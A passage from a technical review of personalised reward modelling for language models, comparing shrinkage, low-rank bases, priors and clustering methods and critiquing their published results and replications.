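Suppose the shared model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The predicted ratings are 80 and 75 for the rater with a slope of 5 and an offset of 70, and 80 and 60 for the rater with a slope of 20 and an offset of 40. The model predicts that both raters prefer A, and would do so with any offset and any positive slope, because an increasing line never changes the order of two scores.

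Raj states this as a proposition and confirms it on PRISM, where held-out accuracy is 68.34% with both the shared line and PEBS. One of the 1,394 raters had a negative slope, but it was too slight to affect the figure.

If a rater prefers B, the prediction is wrong both before and after the correction. A negative slope would fix this pair but reverse every other pair as well. PEBS also can't help the two coffee drinkers from the first section, because a linear correction turns the pooled model's equal scores into equal ratings. The raters whose comparisons trained the shared model determine which responses count as better, and PEBS adjusts only the numbers attached to that order.

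The slope can still change how confident a prediction is, because a larger slope widens the gap between two scores. On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss improved by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero, so a minority of pairs accounts for the gain. Raj attributes the gain to raters with unusual offsets. That can't be right if the same rater judged both responses in a pair, because the offset then cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The offset therefore doesn't help PEBS predict choices, although it contributes more than any other part to predicting ratings.

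Scale use matters more when somebody combines several people's ratings. Suppose one rater gives A 90 and B 10, while two others give A 45 and B 55. The averages are 60 for A and 40 for B, so A wins although two of the three prefer B. Dividing each rater's gap by that rater's slope would reduce the first rater's influence. Whether that is desirable depends on why the first rater's gap is so large. That rater may care much more about the choice, which Kirk and colleagues wanted the slider to capture, or may just use more of the slider's range.

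Raj also reports gains in training. In one experiment, the uncorrected reward collapsed once the language model moved far enough from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not. In another, Raj used corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new language models on them. Accuracy on pairs from unseen raters rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But when the slopes are positive, the correction does not change the winner of any pair from a single rater. The improvement is therefore hard to attribute to the correction without a comparison against labels from the uncorrected scores.

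A method that can reorder items has more room to improve. On PluriHarms, Li, Mire and colleagues showed the language model GPT-4.1 100 of one person's ratings and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its average absolute error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when the examples used the average rating across all raters instead. Some of that improvement must come from scale use, so we can't tell from this result how much reordering adds.

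### Who gains and who loses

Compared with the single shared line, PEBS improved predictions for 1,002 PRISM raters (71.9%) and worsened them for 392 (28.1%). Raj presents the 28.1% as the usual drawback of shrinkage, which is accurate on average but wrong for the rare extreme rater. I don't think this comparison supports that explanation. The shared line already treats every rater as average, so unusual raters have the most to gain from using PEBS instead.

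We can check this for the offset. If a rater's true offset is a distance d from the population's, the shared line has a squared error of d². By the error formula in the previous section, the shrunk estimate is worse when d² is below τ²V/(τ² + 2V). With the PRISM values and 49 ratings, this applies to raters within about 3 points of the average. If offsets follow a bell curve, 22% of raters are that close, not far from the 28.1% observed. Most of the raters who do worse with the shrunk estimate are probably typical ones, for whom the shared line was already about right.

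Comparing PEBS with the unpulled personal lines shows how the pull can harm unusual raters. By the limit derived in the previous section, d² < 2τ² + V, the pull increases the error on average for a rater with 49 ratings if their offset is more than about 16 points from the population's. The audit of minority raters that Raj recommends should look at this group, especially those with few ratings. It would also have to check rankings, because an audit of rating error would miss cases where the model ranked responses wrongly for someone with uncommon preferences but ordinary slider habits.

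For every rater, how well PEBS performs depends on the number of ratings they have supplied. With none, it uses the shared line. With about three, it does worse than the shared line, and with five or more it does better. Personal lines without shrinkage need twenty ratings to match the shared line. With correct weights, shrinkage would never do worse on average than the shared line, so the weights are probably unreliable when a rater has supplied only about three ratings. Raj advises using the shared line until a rater has supplied five.

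### Demographic traits are a poor substitute

Demographic facts about new raters seem to be a poor substitute for those five ratings. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted the fitted slopes and offsets. After correction for multiple tests, only the link between gender and offset remained, and it explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. (Kirk and colleagues do not list political orientation among PRISM's demographic questions, so it is unclear how Raj measured it.) *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which trains language models to predict how individuals judge texts, found no relevant associations with raters' backgrounds.

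Other work on PRISM finds differences between groups. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate how consistently raters choose the response with the higher score. People somewhat familiar with language models were more consistent, and people unsure whether they had ever used one were less so. The findings are compatible, because groups can differ on average while the people within each group differ far more. On PluriHarms, ten of thirteen demographic and psychological measures were statistically significant predictors of harm ratings, but the model explained only 2.3% of the variance. That figure understates how well the traits predict differences between raters, since most of the variation in the ratings comes from the prompts.

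## Reward functions built from a shared basis

In low-rank personalisation, all raters share a small set of reward functions, called a basis, and each rater has one weight per function. This is a compromise between a personal slope and offset, which can't reorder two responses, and a personal reward head, which has thousands of weights to fit from a handful of comparisons.

Two basis functions are enough to represent the two coffee drinkers from the first section. One function scores iced coffee at 2, lukewarm at 0 and hot at −2, and the other reverses these scores. Each drinker has a weight of 1 on one function and 0 on the other. Someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 scores iced coffee at 1 and hot coffee at −1, a milder version of the iced drinker's taste. Since the two weights add up to one, fitting the model to a new person means estimating a single number.

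### Fitting the basis and the weights

Bose and colleagues introduced LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, in April 2025, adapting a technique from recommender systems. Applied to rewards, the technique would use a table with a row for each rater and a column for each response. If every row is a weighted sum of the same few rows, the table has low rank, and a few known entries in a rater's row can be enough to fill in the rest. A language model can produce too many responses for each to have a column, so LoRe learns functions that can score any response.

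In their experiments, the frozen body of the Skywork reward model turns each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and each basis function is a reward head on those numbers. Rater u's reward is

reward for rater u = w₁ × basis function 1 + … + w_B × basis function B,

where u's weights w₁ to w_B are never negative and add up to one. Five basis functions have 20,480 weights between them, which all raters share, and each rater adds only five more.

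LoRe fits the basis and the raters' weights together, by minimising

Σ over raters u of (1/n_u) × Σ over u's comparisons of log(1 + e^−g).

Here n_u is the number of comparisons u made, and g is u's reward for the preferred response minus u's reward for the rejected one. The logarithm is the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section. It is about 0.69 when g is 0, 0.13 when g is 2, and 2.13 when g is −2.

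Dividing by n_u gives every rater the same total influence on the basis, however many comparisons they made. Eldagla and colleagues instead compute their population direction from a sum over all comparisons, so raters who made more comparisons have more influence. Neither choice is obviously right, because equal influence is fairer to people who rated little, but their few comparisons are the noisiest guide to what they want.

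Bose and colleagues used validation data to choose the number of basis functions, between 2 and 50. This number restricts the model only if it is smaller than the number of raters. Their Reddit TL;DR experiment trained on 20 workers, so 20 basis functions would have been enough to give each worker a separate reward head.

For a new rater, LoRe freezes the basis and chooses the weights that minimise the same loss on that rater's comparisons. Suppose a new rater compares iced with lukewarm coffee five times and picks iced four times. If w is the weight on the function that favours iced coffee, the reward gap between the two drinks is 2w − 2(1 − w) = 4w − 2. The best fit predicts iced with probability 0.8, which needs a gap of about 1.39, so w is 0.85. If the rater picks iced all five times, w rises to its maximum of 1, which gives a gap of 2 and a predicted probability of 0.88.

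The limit at 1 solves one problem with separate reward heads, whose weights can grow forever when a rater's few choices all agree. But LoRe doesn't pull a rater's weights toward the average. Under the published objective, five unanimous choices are enough to move a rater's weights to one end of the range. With no comparisons, every set of weights fits equally well, so an engineer has to add a rule for new raters, such as starting them at the average weights of existing raters.

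### What non-negative weights rule out

With a single basis function, every rater's weight must equal one, so every rater gets the same reward function and the method becomes a pooled reward model that counts raters equally. If the function favours iced coffee, the model cannot represent someone who prefers hot coffee.

Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this using 60 simulated raters with conflicting tastes. With one basis function, LoRe ranked 51% of held-out pairs correctly, which is close to guessing. Their method, which allows negative weights, reached 89% with one basis function because a negative weight turns a like into a dislike. LoRe also reached 89% with two basis functions, because it could then learn a function and its negative.

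The same limit applies in a weaker form to larger bases. A rater's predicted difference in score between two responses is a weighted average of the basis functions' differences, so it lies between the smallest and the largest of them. If every basis function scores response A above response B, the model predicts that every rater prefers A, including those who actually prefer B.

In principle, one extra basis function is enough to remove this limit on rankings. Two directions can be combined into any direction in a plane if their weights can take either sign. With non-negative weights, this takes three directions arranged in a triangle around zero, and requiring the weights to sum to one still limits how strong a preference can be. But fitting the functions may not produce this arrangement. If nearly all the training raters share a preference, all the fitted functions may reflect it, and the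 basis then cannot represent a new rater who disagrees.

Allowing negative weights is risky when data are scarce. In the earlier example of a rater who likes short answers, five comparisons suggest the opposite preference about one time in eight. A model with signed weights can then completely reverse that rater's preferences, which cannot happen if the weight on a function that favours brevity must be non-negative. Requiring non-negative weights therefore protects typical raters from noise, but serves raters who really do hold the opposite taste less well.

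Complete reversals seem to be rare in real data, at least along the main direction. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one basis function with signed weights to 200 Community Alignment raters five times, and only 13 of the 1,000 fitted weights were negative. But a penalty kept the weights close to the population's, so some raters with opposite tastes may have received positive weights because there was too little evidence to overcome the penalty.

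### The anchor

The published objective lets the basis functions point in any direction. LoRe's released code includes an optional penalty, which Eldagla and colleagues call an anchor, that pulls them toward the pretrained reward head. The penalty uses the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores their lengths. The setting α controls its strength, and α = 0 gives the published objective.

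As α increases, the basis functions align more closely with the head. In the limit, each one is the head multiplied by some positive number, and so is every mixture of them. The model then ranks any two responses as the head does for every rater, whatever the rater's weights. The weights can still change the probabilities the model predicts for a rater's choices, as the slopes do in PEBS, but not which response it predicts the rater will prefer.

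A penalty that falls short of this limit still narrows the range of raters the model can represent. Suppose the head rewards only accuracy, and the anchor holds two basis functions close to it. Both give accuracy a weight of 1, but one gives brevity a weight of +0.2 and the other −0.2. Every mixture of the two then has a weight of 1 on accuracy and between −0.2 and +0.2 on brevity, so the model can't represent a rater who would give up a unit of accuracy for a unit of brevity. With signed weights it could, because 2.5 times the first function minus 2.5 times the second has a weight of 1 on brevity and 0 on accuracy. Both the anchor and the sign restriction are needed to confine every rater to a cone around the head.

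Personal shrinkage, the squared penalty in the second section, acts on one rater's departure from the baseline, and its effect fades as that rater makes more comparisons. The anchor acts on the functions that all raters share, so a rater with four thousand comparisons is confined to the same cone as a rater with four, and can widen it only by changing the basis for everyone. Making more comparisons doesn't increase a rater's influence on the basis, because the objective divides each rater's loss by their number of comparisons.

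The two penalties can also pull a rater's reward function toward different preferences. The anchor pulls it toward those in an older model's training data, while shrinkage toward a fitted average pulls it toward those of the current raters. On PRISM, the population direction was more accurate than the head, so a strong anchor would have pulled every rater's reward function toward the less accurate head.

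### The published results and the correction

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, splitting 1,286 participants into equal groups of seen and unseen raters and averaging the results over 20 random splits. They reported held-out accuracy of 71.0% for LoRe, against 62.5% for a pooled model and 58.0% for the pretrained head. LoRe scored 71.0% on both seen and unseen raters, although the unseen raters supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average. PAL, another personalised method in the test, scored 70.8% on seen raters but only 59.0% on unseen ones.

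Eldagla and colleagues later reported two faults in the released code. The first concerned the anchor. The code loaded the Skywork model with a software class that loads the body without the reward head. It then took the last linear layer it could find, which was part of the body's final block, and used one column of that layer as the reward direction. The anchor would therefore have pulled the basis toward a more or less arbitrary direction. The code also used this column as the base reward model against which it measured improvement.

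The second fault was the bracketed formatting of rejected responses described in the first section. A single direction that detects brackets separates almost every preferred response from the rejected one, so all the basis functions converged on it. Mixing identical functions in different proportions always gives the same function, so the model was highly accurate for every rater but not personalised.

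Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way and removed 151 turns that had no rejected response. These changes lowered LoRe's held-out accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, level with the pretrained head. They probably tested on PRISM, where the head scores 0.590, rather than on Community Alignment, where it scores about 0.64.

The released code produced the 0.98 in this replication, whereas the published accuracy is 71.0%. It is unclear how much the formatting fault changed the published accuracies. A pooled model trained on the same faulty pairs should also have reached about 0.98, because it needs only one direction to detect the brackets. The published pooled model reached only 62.5%, so the fault can't have affected the published runs in the same way. The 71.0% is still unreliable, and there is no corrected figure from the original experiment.

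Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give some idea of what LoRe can do in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. They reran LoRe and a pooled model on the same three datasets, but used a much smaller language model, Qwen3-0.6B, as the body and trained all of it instead of freezing it. The table gives average accuracy for seen and unseen raters.

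| Dataset | LoRe, published | Pooled model, published | LoRe, rerun | Pooled model, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 71.0% | 62.5% | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 pairs per seen worker | 65.6% | 60.0% | 61.3% | 59.5% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen worker | 66.5% | 63.7% | 61.7% | 60.9% |
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 93.8% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| PersonalLLM, most similar users | 96.0% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

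In the rerun, LoRe has no advantage on PRISM and a small one on TL;DR, where each worker supplied far more comparisons. Its result on PersonalLLM is surprising, because the simulated users there are the kind of mixtures LoRe assumes. LoRe can also reproduce any pooled model by making all its basis functions identical, so if it does worse on held-out pairs, the cause must be overfitting or failed optimisation rather than a lack of flexibility.

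Lee and colleagues were testing their own rival method, so they had less reason to make LoRe perform well, although they tuned each method by its original protocol. LoRe may also work less well with a small, fully trained body than with a large frozen one. Still, their PRISM result agrees with the corrected replication, which used the original Skywork body.

LoRe clearly overfitted in the replication on Community Alignment. After the corrections, it ranked 99.5% of training pairs correctly but only 61% of held-out pairs, compared with 64% for the pretrained head. With eight basis functions, it had about 33,000 shared weights for about 27,000 training pairs, and the objective had no penalty on large weights. With a single basis function, its accuracy was within half a percentage point of the pretrained head's. Low-rank methods limit the number of personal weights, but the shared weights can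 still memorise the data.

Eldagla and colleagues ran these tests without the anchor and called this the setting most favourable to LoRe. That seems wrong, because LoRe scored 61% in their tests, and a very strong anchor would have reproduced the head's ranking and therefore its 64%. An anchor can protect the shared part from overfitting, though it also removes what is personal about the model.

### Other ways to divide what is shared

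Several other methods combine a large shared part with a small personal one. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces PReF, and Barreto and colleagues propose a reward-feature model. Both have nearly the same structure as LoRe. PAL places raters and responses in a common space. Another approach uses shared low-rank adapters to change the body of the reward model.

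| Method | Shared by all raters | Personal to each rater | Main limit on the personal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | basis functions on a frozen body | non-negative weights that sum to one | must be a mixture of the basis functions |
| PReF | basis functions and the network that computes them | weights of either sign | a penalty pulls the weights toward zero |
| Reward features | features and the network that computes them | weights of either sign | the number of features |
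| PAL | prototype points and the map into the common space | non-negative weights that sum to one | must be a mixture of the prototypes |
| Shared low-rank adapter | the body and one factor of the adapter | the other factor | the rank of the adapter |

PReF's squared penalty pulls each rater's weights toward zero, where every response gets the same reward. The model therefore treats a rater with very little data as nearly indifferent, not as an average person. The penalty makes predictions less confident without adding information about what most people like. This may explain why, in Lee and colleagues' results for PersonalLLM's most diverse users, PReF ranked 94.4% of pairs correctly for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new ones. A pooled model, which applies average preferences to everyone, reached about 90% for both groups, so average preferences were a much better first guess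 for new users there than indifference.

PReF compensates for scarce data by choosing its questions. After each answer, it finds which combination of the rater's weights is most uncertain, then generates two responses that differ mainly along that combination. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. This requires choosing the questions, so it doesn't help with comparisons already collected.

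The evidence for PReF comes largely from language models simulating raters. Shenfeld and colleagues initialise the basis from a table of raters and response pairs, which requires many raters to judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants hardly ever did, so Shenfeld and colleagues added simulated judgements until each prompt had 50. Their PRISM results therefore mostly show how well PReF predicts the preferences of simulated people.

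They also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using a basis learned from simulated raters. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to train their personal weights, then 15 more between a personalised response and GPT-4o's ordinary one. The volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). No volunteer saw responses fitted to somebody else or to the average volunteer, so some of the preference may reflect changes that most people would have liked.

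Barreto and colleagues tested whether the shared features must be learned from data that identifies the raters. They refitted only the final layer of a pooled reward model to each new simulated rater, using ten comparisons. This did no better than the unchanged pooled model, whereas features learned with rater identities did better. They concluded that pooled training produces features that miss much of the variation between people. If so, LoRe is at a disadvantage, because its frozen layers come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences. But the refitted layer had far more weights than the 32 in the reward-feature model, so ten comparisons may have been too few to fit it.

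Accuracy also depends on the number of learned features. The simulated raters had 13 independent likes and dislikes, which allowed 8,192 combinations of tastes. With 32 or more learned features, accuracy hardly fell as the raters' tastes became more varied. A model with fewer features than there are independent tastes can't represent some combinations, however many comparisons a rater makes.

PAL gives each rater an ideal point and rewards responses more the closer they are to it. Bose and colleagues describe a version in which the ideal point is a mixture of shared prototype points, with weights like LoRe's. An ideal point suits preferences for a particular amount of something. If coffee temperature runs from −1 for iced to +1 for hot, someone whose ideal is 0 prefers lukewarm to either. A reward that is a weight times temperature always favours one extreme. A basis function could still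 represent this taste if it had learned to peak in the middle.

PAL also has a shared baseline that is easy to miss. If y is a response's position and z is the rater's ideal point, the reward is

−|y − z|² = −|y|² + 2y·z − |z|².

The first term doesn't depend on the rater, the second is a personal weighting of the response's position, and the last is the same for every response, so it cancels in a comparison. PAL therefore adds a personal weighting to a shared baseline that penalises responses far from the centre of the space. The baseline applies in full to every rater, and it is the whole reward for a rater whose ideal point is at the centre. In a second version of PAL, the reward is a weighted sum without this baseline, which makes it a special case of LoRe's formula.

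Shared low-rank adapters personalise the body of the model. An adapter changes a layer's weights by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and an adapter of rank 8, each matrix has 32,768 entries, compared with nearly 17 million in the layer itself. If all raters share one matrix and each has their own version of the other, the model can compute different features for different people, which LoRe's frozen body cannot do. But each rater then has 32,768 personal numbers for a single layer, whereas LoRe has at most 50 for the whole model. Fitting that many numbers from twenty comparisons would require a strong penalty to keep the rater's matrix near a shared one.

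## Priors, prototypes and shared user embeddings

LoRe limits what a rater's reward can be, but its published objective does not pull one rater's weights toward another's. Other methods build such a pull into how they represent a rater. They differ in what a new rater starts with and in how quickly that rater's own comparisons outweigh that starting point.

### An average fitted along with the raters

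Bai and colleagues' image model has the simplest design, with a fitted population average, G, and a penalised deviation for each person. Someone who has made no choices gets G, and each later choice can move their weights away from it.

Bai and colleagues fit G and the deviations together, so G becomes the plain mean of the personal weights, which minimises the penalty. Each person counts once in that mean, whether they made 500 choices or 15. But the weights of someone with 15 choices come largely from G, so they do little to move it.

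In this experiment, personal weights were 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points more accurate than a single set of weights for everyone, even among the 66 people with only 11 to 20 training pairs. Fitting G jointly gave a much smaller gain over fitting a population vector first and then pulling each person's weights toward it. Joint fitting was 1.1 points more accurate for the 55 people with 21 to 30 pairs, 0.7 points more accurate for the 120 people with 31 to 60, and no better for those with the fewest. Each person had 50 test pairs, so the average for 55 people has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. Both versions pull people toward an average, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the pull itself helps.

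### A shared starting point

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the penalty with a shared starting point. Their method, meta reward modelling, gives each rater weights on two basis functions and trains in two loops. The inner loop starts every rater at the same weights and takes one gradient step, using a tenth of the rater's comparisons. The outer loop tests the updated weights on the other nine-tenths, then adjusts the starting weights and the basis functions to improve that result. A rater with no data gets the starting weights. For a new rater with a few comparisons, the method updates those weights with one or a few gradient steps.

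Stopping after a few steps acts like a penalty, as the earlier example with a single weight for brevity shows. The rater's own loss is (θ − x)²/(2V), so its slope at θ is (θ − x)/V. A gradient step of size a therefore covers a fraction a/V of the distance to x, the rater's own estimate. After k steps from the shared value,

estimate = w × own + (1 − w) × shared, where w = 1 − (1 − a/V)^k.

With a step size of 0.1 and four steps, w is 0.34 after four comparisons, close to the 0.36 from the squared penalty. The minority rater whose own estimate was −1.25 ends up at +0.23, compared with +0.19 under the penalty. After twenty comparisons, w is 0.94, compared with 0.74 under the penalty, so this pull fades faster. It would disappear with unlimited steps, so the number of steps can substitute for the penalty strength.

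The experiments may not behave this way, because they use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by its recent size. If Adam starts afresh for each rater, its first step changes every weight by about the learning rate (0.001 on PRISM), however many comparisons the rater has made. More comparisons would still make the step's direction more reliable.

On PRISM, the method reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 63.1% when Cai and colleagues fitted each rater's weights without the learned start. A pooled model reached 64.4%, so pooling alone provides most of the improvement. The outer loop also gives more weight to raters whose loss is still high after their step. This moves the start from the average toward raters who are hard to fit, whether their tastes are unusual or their choices are inconsistent. Removing the extra weight lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points, less than the typical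 variation between random splits.

### A generic user embedding

P-RLHF, the method of Li and colleagues, adds a rater's personal offset to the common part and gives the language model the resulting block of numbers before the prompt, as if they were a few extra words. In the version they tested, they train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The implied reward of a response depends on how much more likely training has made that response.

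Each comparison enters the loss twice. The first term uses the rater's own block, and the second uses the common part alone, as though the comparison came from a stranger. Training minimises

α × loss with the rater's block + (1 − α) × loss with the common part,

with α set to 0.5 in the main experiments. Without the second term, the division between common part and offsets would be arbitrary. One could add anything to the common part, subtract it from every offset, and leave the predictions for all known raters unchanged. A new rater would then receive a block that nobody had trained to work by itself. The second term makes the common part predict everybody's comparisons, which is the task of a pooled model.

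The personalised model seems to work as intended. Li and colleagues replaced the choices of ten Reddit TL;DR workers with simulated ones, so that each worker always preferred the longer summary or always preferred the shorter one. The personalised model ranked 91% of these workers' pairs correctly, compared with 59% for an ordinary model. Both models scored about 55% for workers outside the training data.

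However, the second term does not pull known raters toward the common part. The loss does not penalise large offsets, so only the limited amount of training stops the offset for a rater with five comparisons from growing as large as the offset for a rater with two thousand. The ten workers supplied 23,299 training comparisons in total, so the experiment did not test how the method performs when data is scarce. A new rater gets the common part until engineers train an offset for them, although the model can also use a written self-description.

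A variant builds each rater's block as a weighted combination of 10 or 100 shared blocks. On PRISM, GPT-4o compared responses from three models, which used 10 shared blocks, 100 shared blocks and individual offsets, with those from a model trained without such blocks. Each of the three won between 62% and 66% of its comparisons. All four models also received the participants' background details and stated preferences. The test covered only 76 conversation turns from 20 people, too few to show which of the three performed best.

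### A code inferred from the comparisons

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses a shared network called an encoder to turn a rater's comparisons into a code, a short list of numbers meant to summarise their taste. A shared reward model uses this code to score each response. The method stores no trained numbers for individual raters, so it can handle a new rater by passing their comparisons through the encoder, without further training.

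The encoder produces a normal distribution for each entry of the code, with a mean m and a variance s², and the reward model receives a random draw from it. The shared baseline is a prior with mean 0 and variance 1 for every entry, and a rater with no data gets a code drawn from that prior. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the rater's distribution is from the prior. For one entry this is

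½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

The m² term is a squared penalty that pulls the mean toward zero. The other terms are zero when s² is 1 and rise as the distribution narrows, so they penalise the encoder for certainty. Consistent evidence from many comparisons can outweigh that penalty.

If β is too large, the penalty on divergence outweighs any evidence about a rater. Suppose the two coffee drinkers choose between iced and lukewarm coffee. Knowing which drinker is choosing lowers the average loss per comparison by about 0.33, from 0.69 to 0.37. A code that identifies the drinker with certainty has an average divergence of at least ln 2, or 0.69. If β multiplies the divergence and the loss is an average over comparisons, the penalty for such a code exceeds the reduction in loss once β is above about 0.47. With a strong enough penalty, the best solution is to give everyone the prior, which statisticians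 call posterior collapse. The codes are then random noise, the reward model learns to ignore them, and every rater gets the same pooled reward.

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found collapse at far weaker penalties. Their simulated raters each cared about one quality of a response, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table shows the share of code entries whose mean varied noticeably between raters.

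| β | Two types of rater, 3-billion-parameter model | Two types, 8-billion-parameter model | Four types, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000003 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.000003 | 88% | 91% | 0% |
| 0.00003 | 14% | 91% | 0% |

Penalty strength can't be the whole explanation, because an informative code incurs almost no penalty at these strengths, and even the weakest penalty produced collapse in every case. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy comparisons make the codes unreliable during training, while the reward model can already predict many choices from the text alone. Once the model ignores the codes, an informative code no longer improves its predictions, so even a tiny penalty is enough to push the codes back to the prior. They also attribute collapse to overly powerful reward models, but the evidence for that is mixed. On a simple task about pets, the larger model did worse (75% accuracy,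 against 99.7% for the smaller), but in the table the smaller model lost more of its code at the largest β.

With four types of rater, the collapsed models were about 57% accurate, the same as a pooled model. Even a code that varies may not be useful. With two types of rater, 88% of the code's entries were active, but accuracy was 62.4%, against 62.3% for pooling. Lee and colleagues reran variational preference learning on PRISM and got a score of 59.2%, against 60.1% for a pooled model. In their own rerun, Cai and colleagues got 64.3%, against 64.4% for pooling. Collapse would produce results like these, but other faults could too.

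Kim and Kim test for a collapsed encoder by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in all of a rater's comparisons and running the encoder again. A working encoder reverses the sign of the rater's mean, while a collapsed one leaves the mean unchanged. Their remedy trains the encoder to reverse the sign and makes other changes to the rater codes and the reward model. It raised accuracy with four types of rater to about 62%. The derivation assumes that reversing a code's sign reverses every predicted choice. If that held exactly, a code of zero would give each response in a pair a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The centre of the prior would then represent indifference, as in PReF, rather than average taste.

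### Keeping the uncertainty about a rater

Lee and colleagues' own method, variational reward factorisation, combines a code of this kind with LoRe's basis functions. The encoder turns each comparison into a normal distribution, and the method multiplies these distributions. If one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 1 and another gives a mean of 0 with variance 4, the result has mean 0.8 and variance 0.8. Comparisons with lower variance count for more, and each further comparison narrows the distribution.

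The distribution narrows as much when comparisons conflict as when they agree. Two comparisons with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.5, whether their means are 1 and −1 or both 1. Lee and colleagues describe two PRISM participants with ten comparisons each, and the one with varied preferences has a wider distribution than the one with consistent preferences. Under their formula, conflict between comparisons doesn't affect the width, so the difference must come from the variances the encoder gave to individual comparisons.

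Each basis function has its own normal distribution in the same space as the codes. A rater's weight on a function is larger when their two distributions are closer in centre and spread, and the weights sum to one. The method then discounts predictions on which the basis functions disagree. The earlier coffee drinker, for example, has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on two functions that score iced coffee 2 points above and 2 points below lukewarm, respectively. The weighted average puts iced 1 point ahead. The method divides that gap by about 1.48, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing iced from 0.73 to 0.66. The discount never changes which response ranks first. It depends on how mixed the weights are, so the same weights get the same discount whether they came from one comparison or a thousand.

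The method's predicted probabilities on PRISM differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a pooled model. The method showed no improvement in the larger Reddit TL;DR setting.

Lee and colleagues also change the prior, replacing the single bell curve around zero with the average of all the basis functions' distributions, which can have a separate peak for each function. They tested this choice by using a different prior and by removing the penalty.

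| Prior | PersonalLLM, most diverse users | Reddit TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen worker | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several centres | 95.3% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| One centre | 91.7% | 61.1% | 60.2% |
| No penalty | 93.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

On PersonalLLM, pulling raters toward one centre worked worse than not pulling them at all. Several centres should do well there, because at this setting each simulated user nearly copies one of ten reward models. The methods rank in the same order on PRISM, where the raters are real people, but the gaps are small and the results vary by 0.3 to 0.7 points between runs.

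For a new PRISM rater with a single comparison, the method was 1.9 points more accurate than PAL, the best competing method. With no comparisons, there are no distributions to multiply, so the natural choice is to average over the prior.

### Pulling raters toward similar raters

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model takes some of a rater's past choices and any criteria the rater has stated, and writes a description of what the rater wants in the current conversation. It then draws up a scoring guide and scores the responses. If a rater has no past choices and no stated criteria, the model has nothing to base the description on.

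The method turns the descriptions into vectors and sorts them into 50 clusters, each with a central point called a prototype. Because each description belongs to a conversation, the same person can fall into different clusters in different conversations. Training then adjusts each prototype to help predict which responses the cluster's members preferred. One squared penalty keeps the prototype near the mean of its cluster, and another keeps it near its position before the last update. Without these penalties, a prototype could drift away from its cluster's members to fit a few of their choices. The method then reassigns each description to the nearest prototype.

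These penalties act on the prototypes. Individual raters are pulled toward their neighbours later, at scoring. The model produces several scores from the rater's own history and several from the histories of the most similar raters in the cluster. The final score is the average of the first set plus the average of the second, so the neighbours always have half the influence. If the rater's own scores favour response A by 2 points on average and the neighbours' favour B by 3, B wins, however many choices the rater has made. More data can improve the rater's description and the choice of neighbours, but it can't reduce the neighbours' share.

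The neighbours' scores were a poor substitute for the rater's own. On a filtered version of PRISM, eight neighbours' scores alone gave 57.7% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for one score from the rater's own history. Sixteen of the rater's own scores gave 66.7%, and adding eight neighbours raised this to 68.1%. Generating 32 of the rater's own scores instead gave 67.7%, a difference within the standard error. Using sixteen neighbours instead of eight lowered accuracy to 64.6%. The neighbours' total weight in the formula is the same in both cases, so the extra neighbours were probably less like the rater.

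### Raters far from every centre

In the earlier example, 90% of raters were at +1.25 for brevity and 10% at −1.25. Suppose the prior has a centre at each of these values, in those proportions, with a variance of 0.1 around each. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a rater belongs to each centre, and the rater's estimate is pulled toward the more probable one. The table compares this prior with the single centre at 1.0, for raters whose own estimates happen to be exactly right, using the same noise as before (V = 4/n).

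| Rater's taste | One centre, 4 comparisons | Two centres, 4 comparisons | One centre, 20 comparisons | Two centres, 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.25, in the smaller group | +0.19 | −0.47 | −0.66 | −1.25 |
| 0, between the groups | +0.64 | +0.91 | +0.26 | +0.67 |
| −3, beyond the smaller group | −0.44 | −1.39 | −1.95 | −1.83 |

With the second centre, the smaller group's estimate now has the right sign after four comparisons. The estimate for the rater at −3 also improves at first, because the nearest centre is at least on the correct side. The estimate for the rater at 0, who doesn't care about brevity, gets worse, because the prior gives such people a low probability and assigns them mostly to the large group. After twenty comparisons, this rater's estimate is still more than twice as far from the truth as it would be with one centre.

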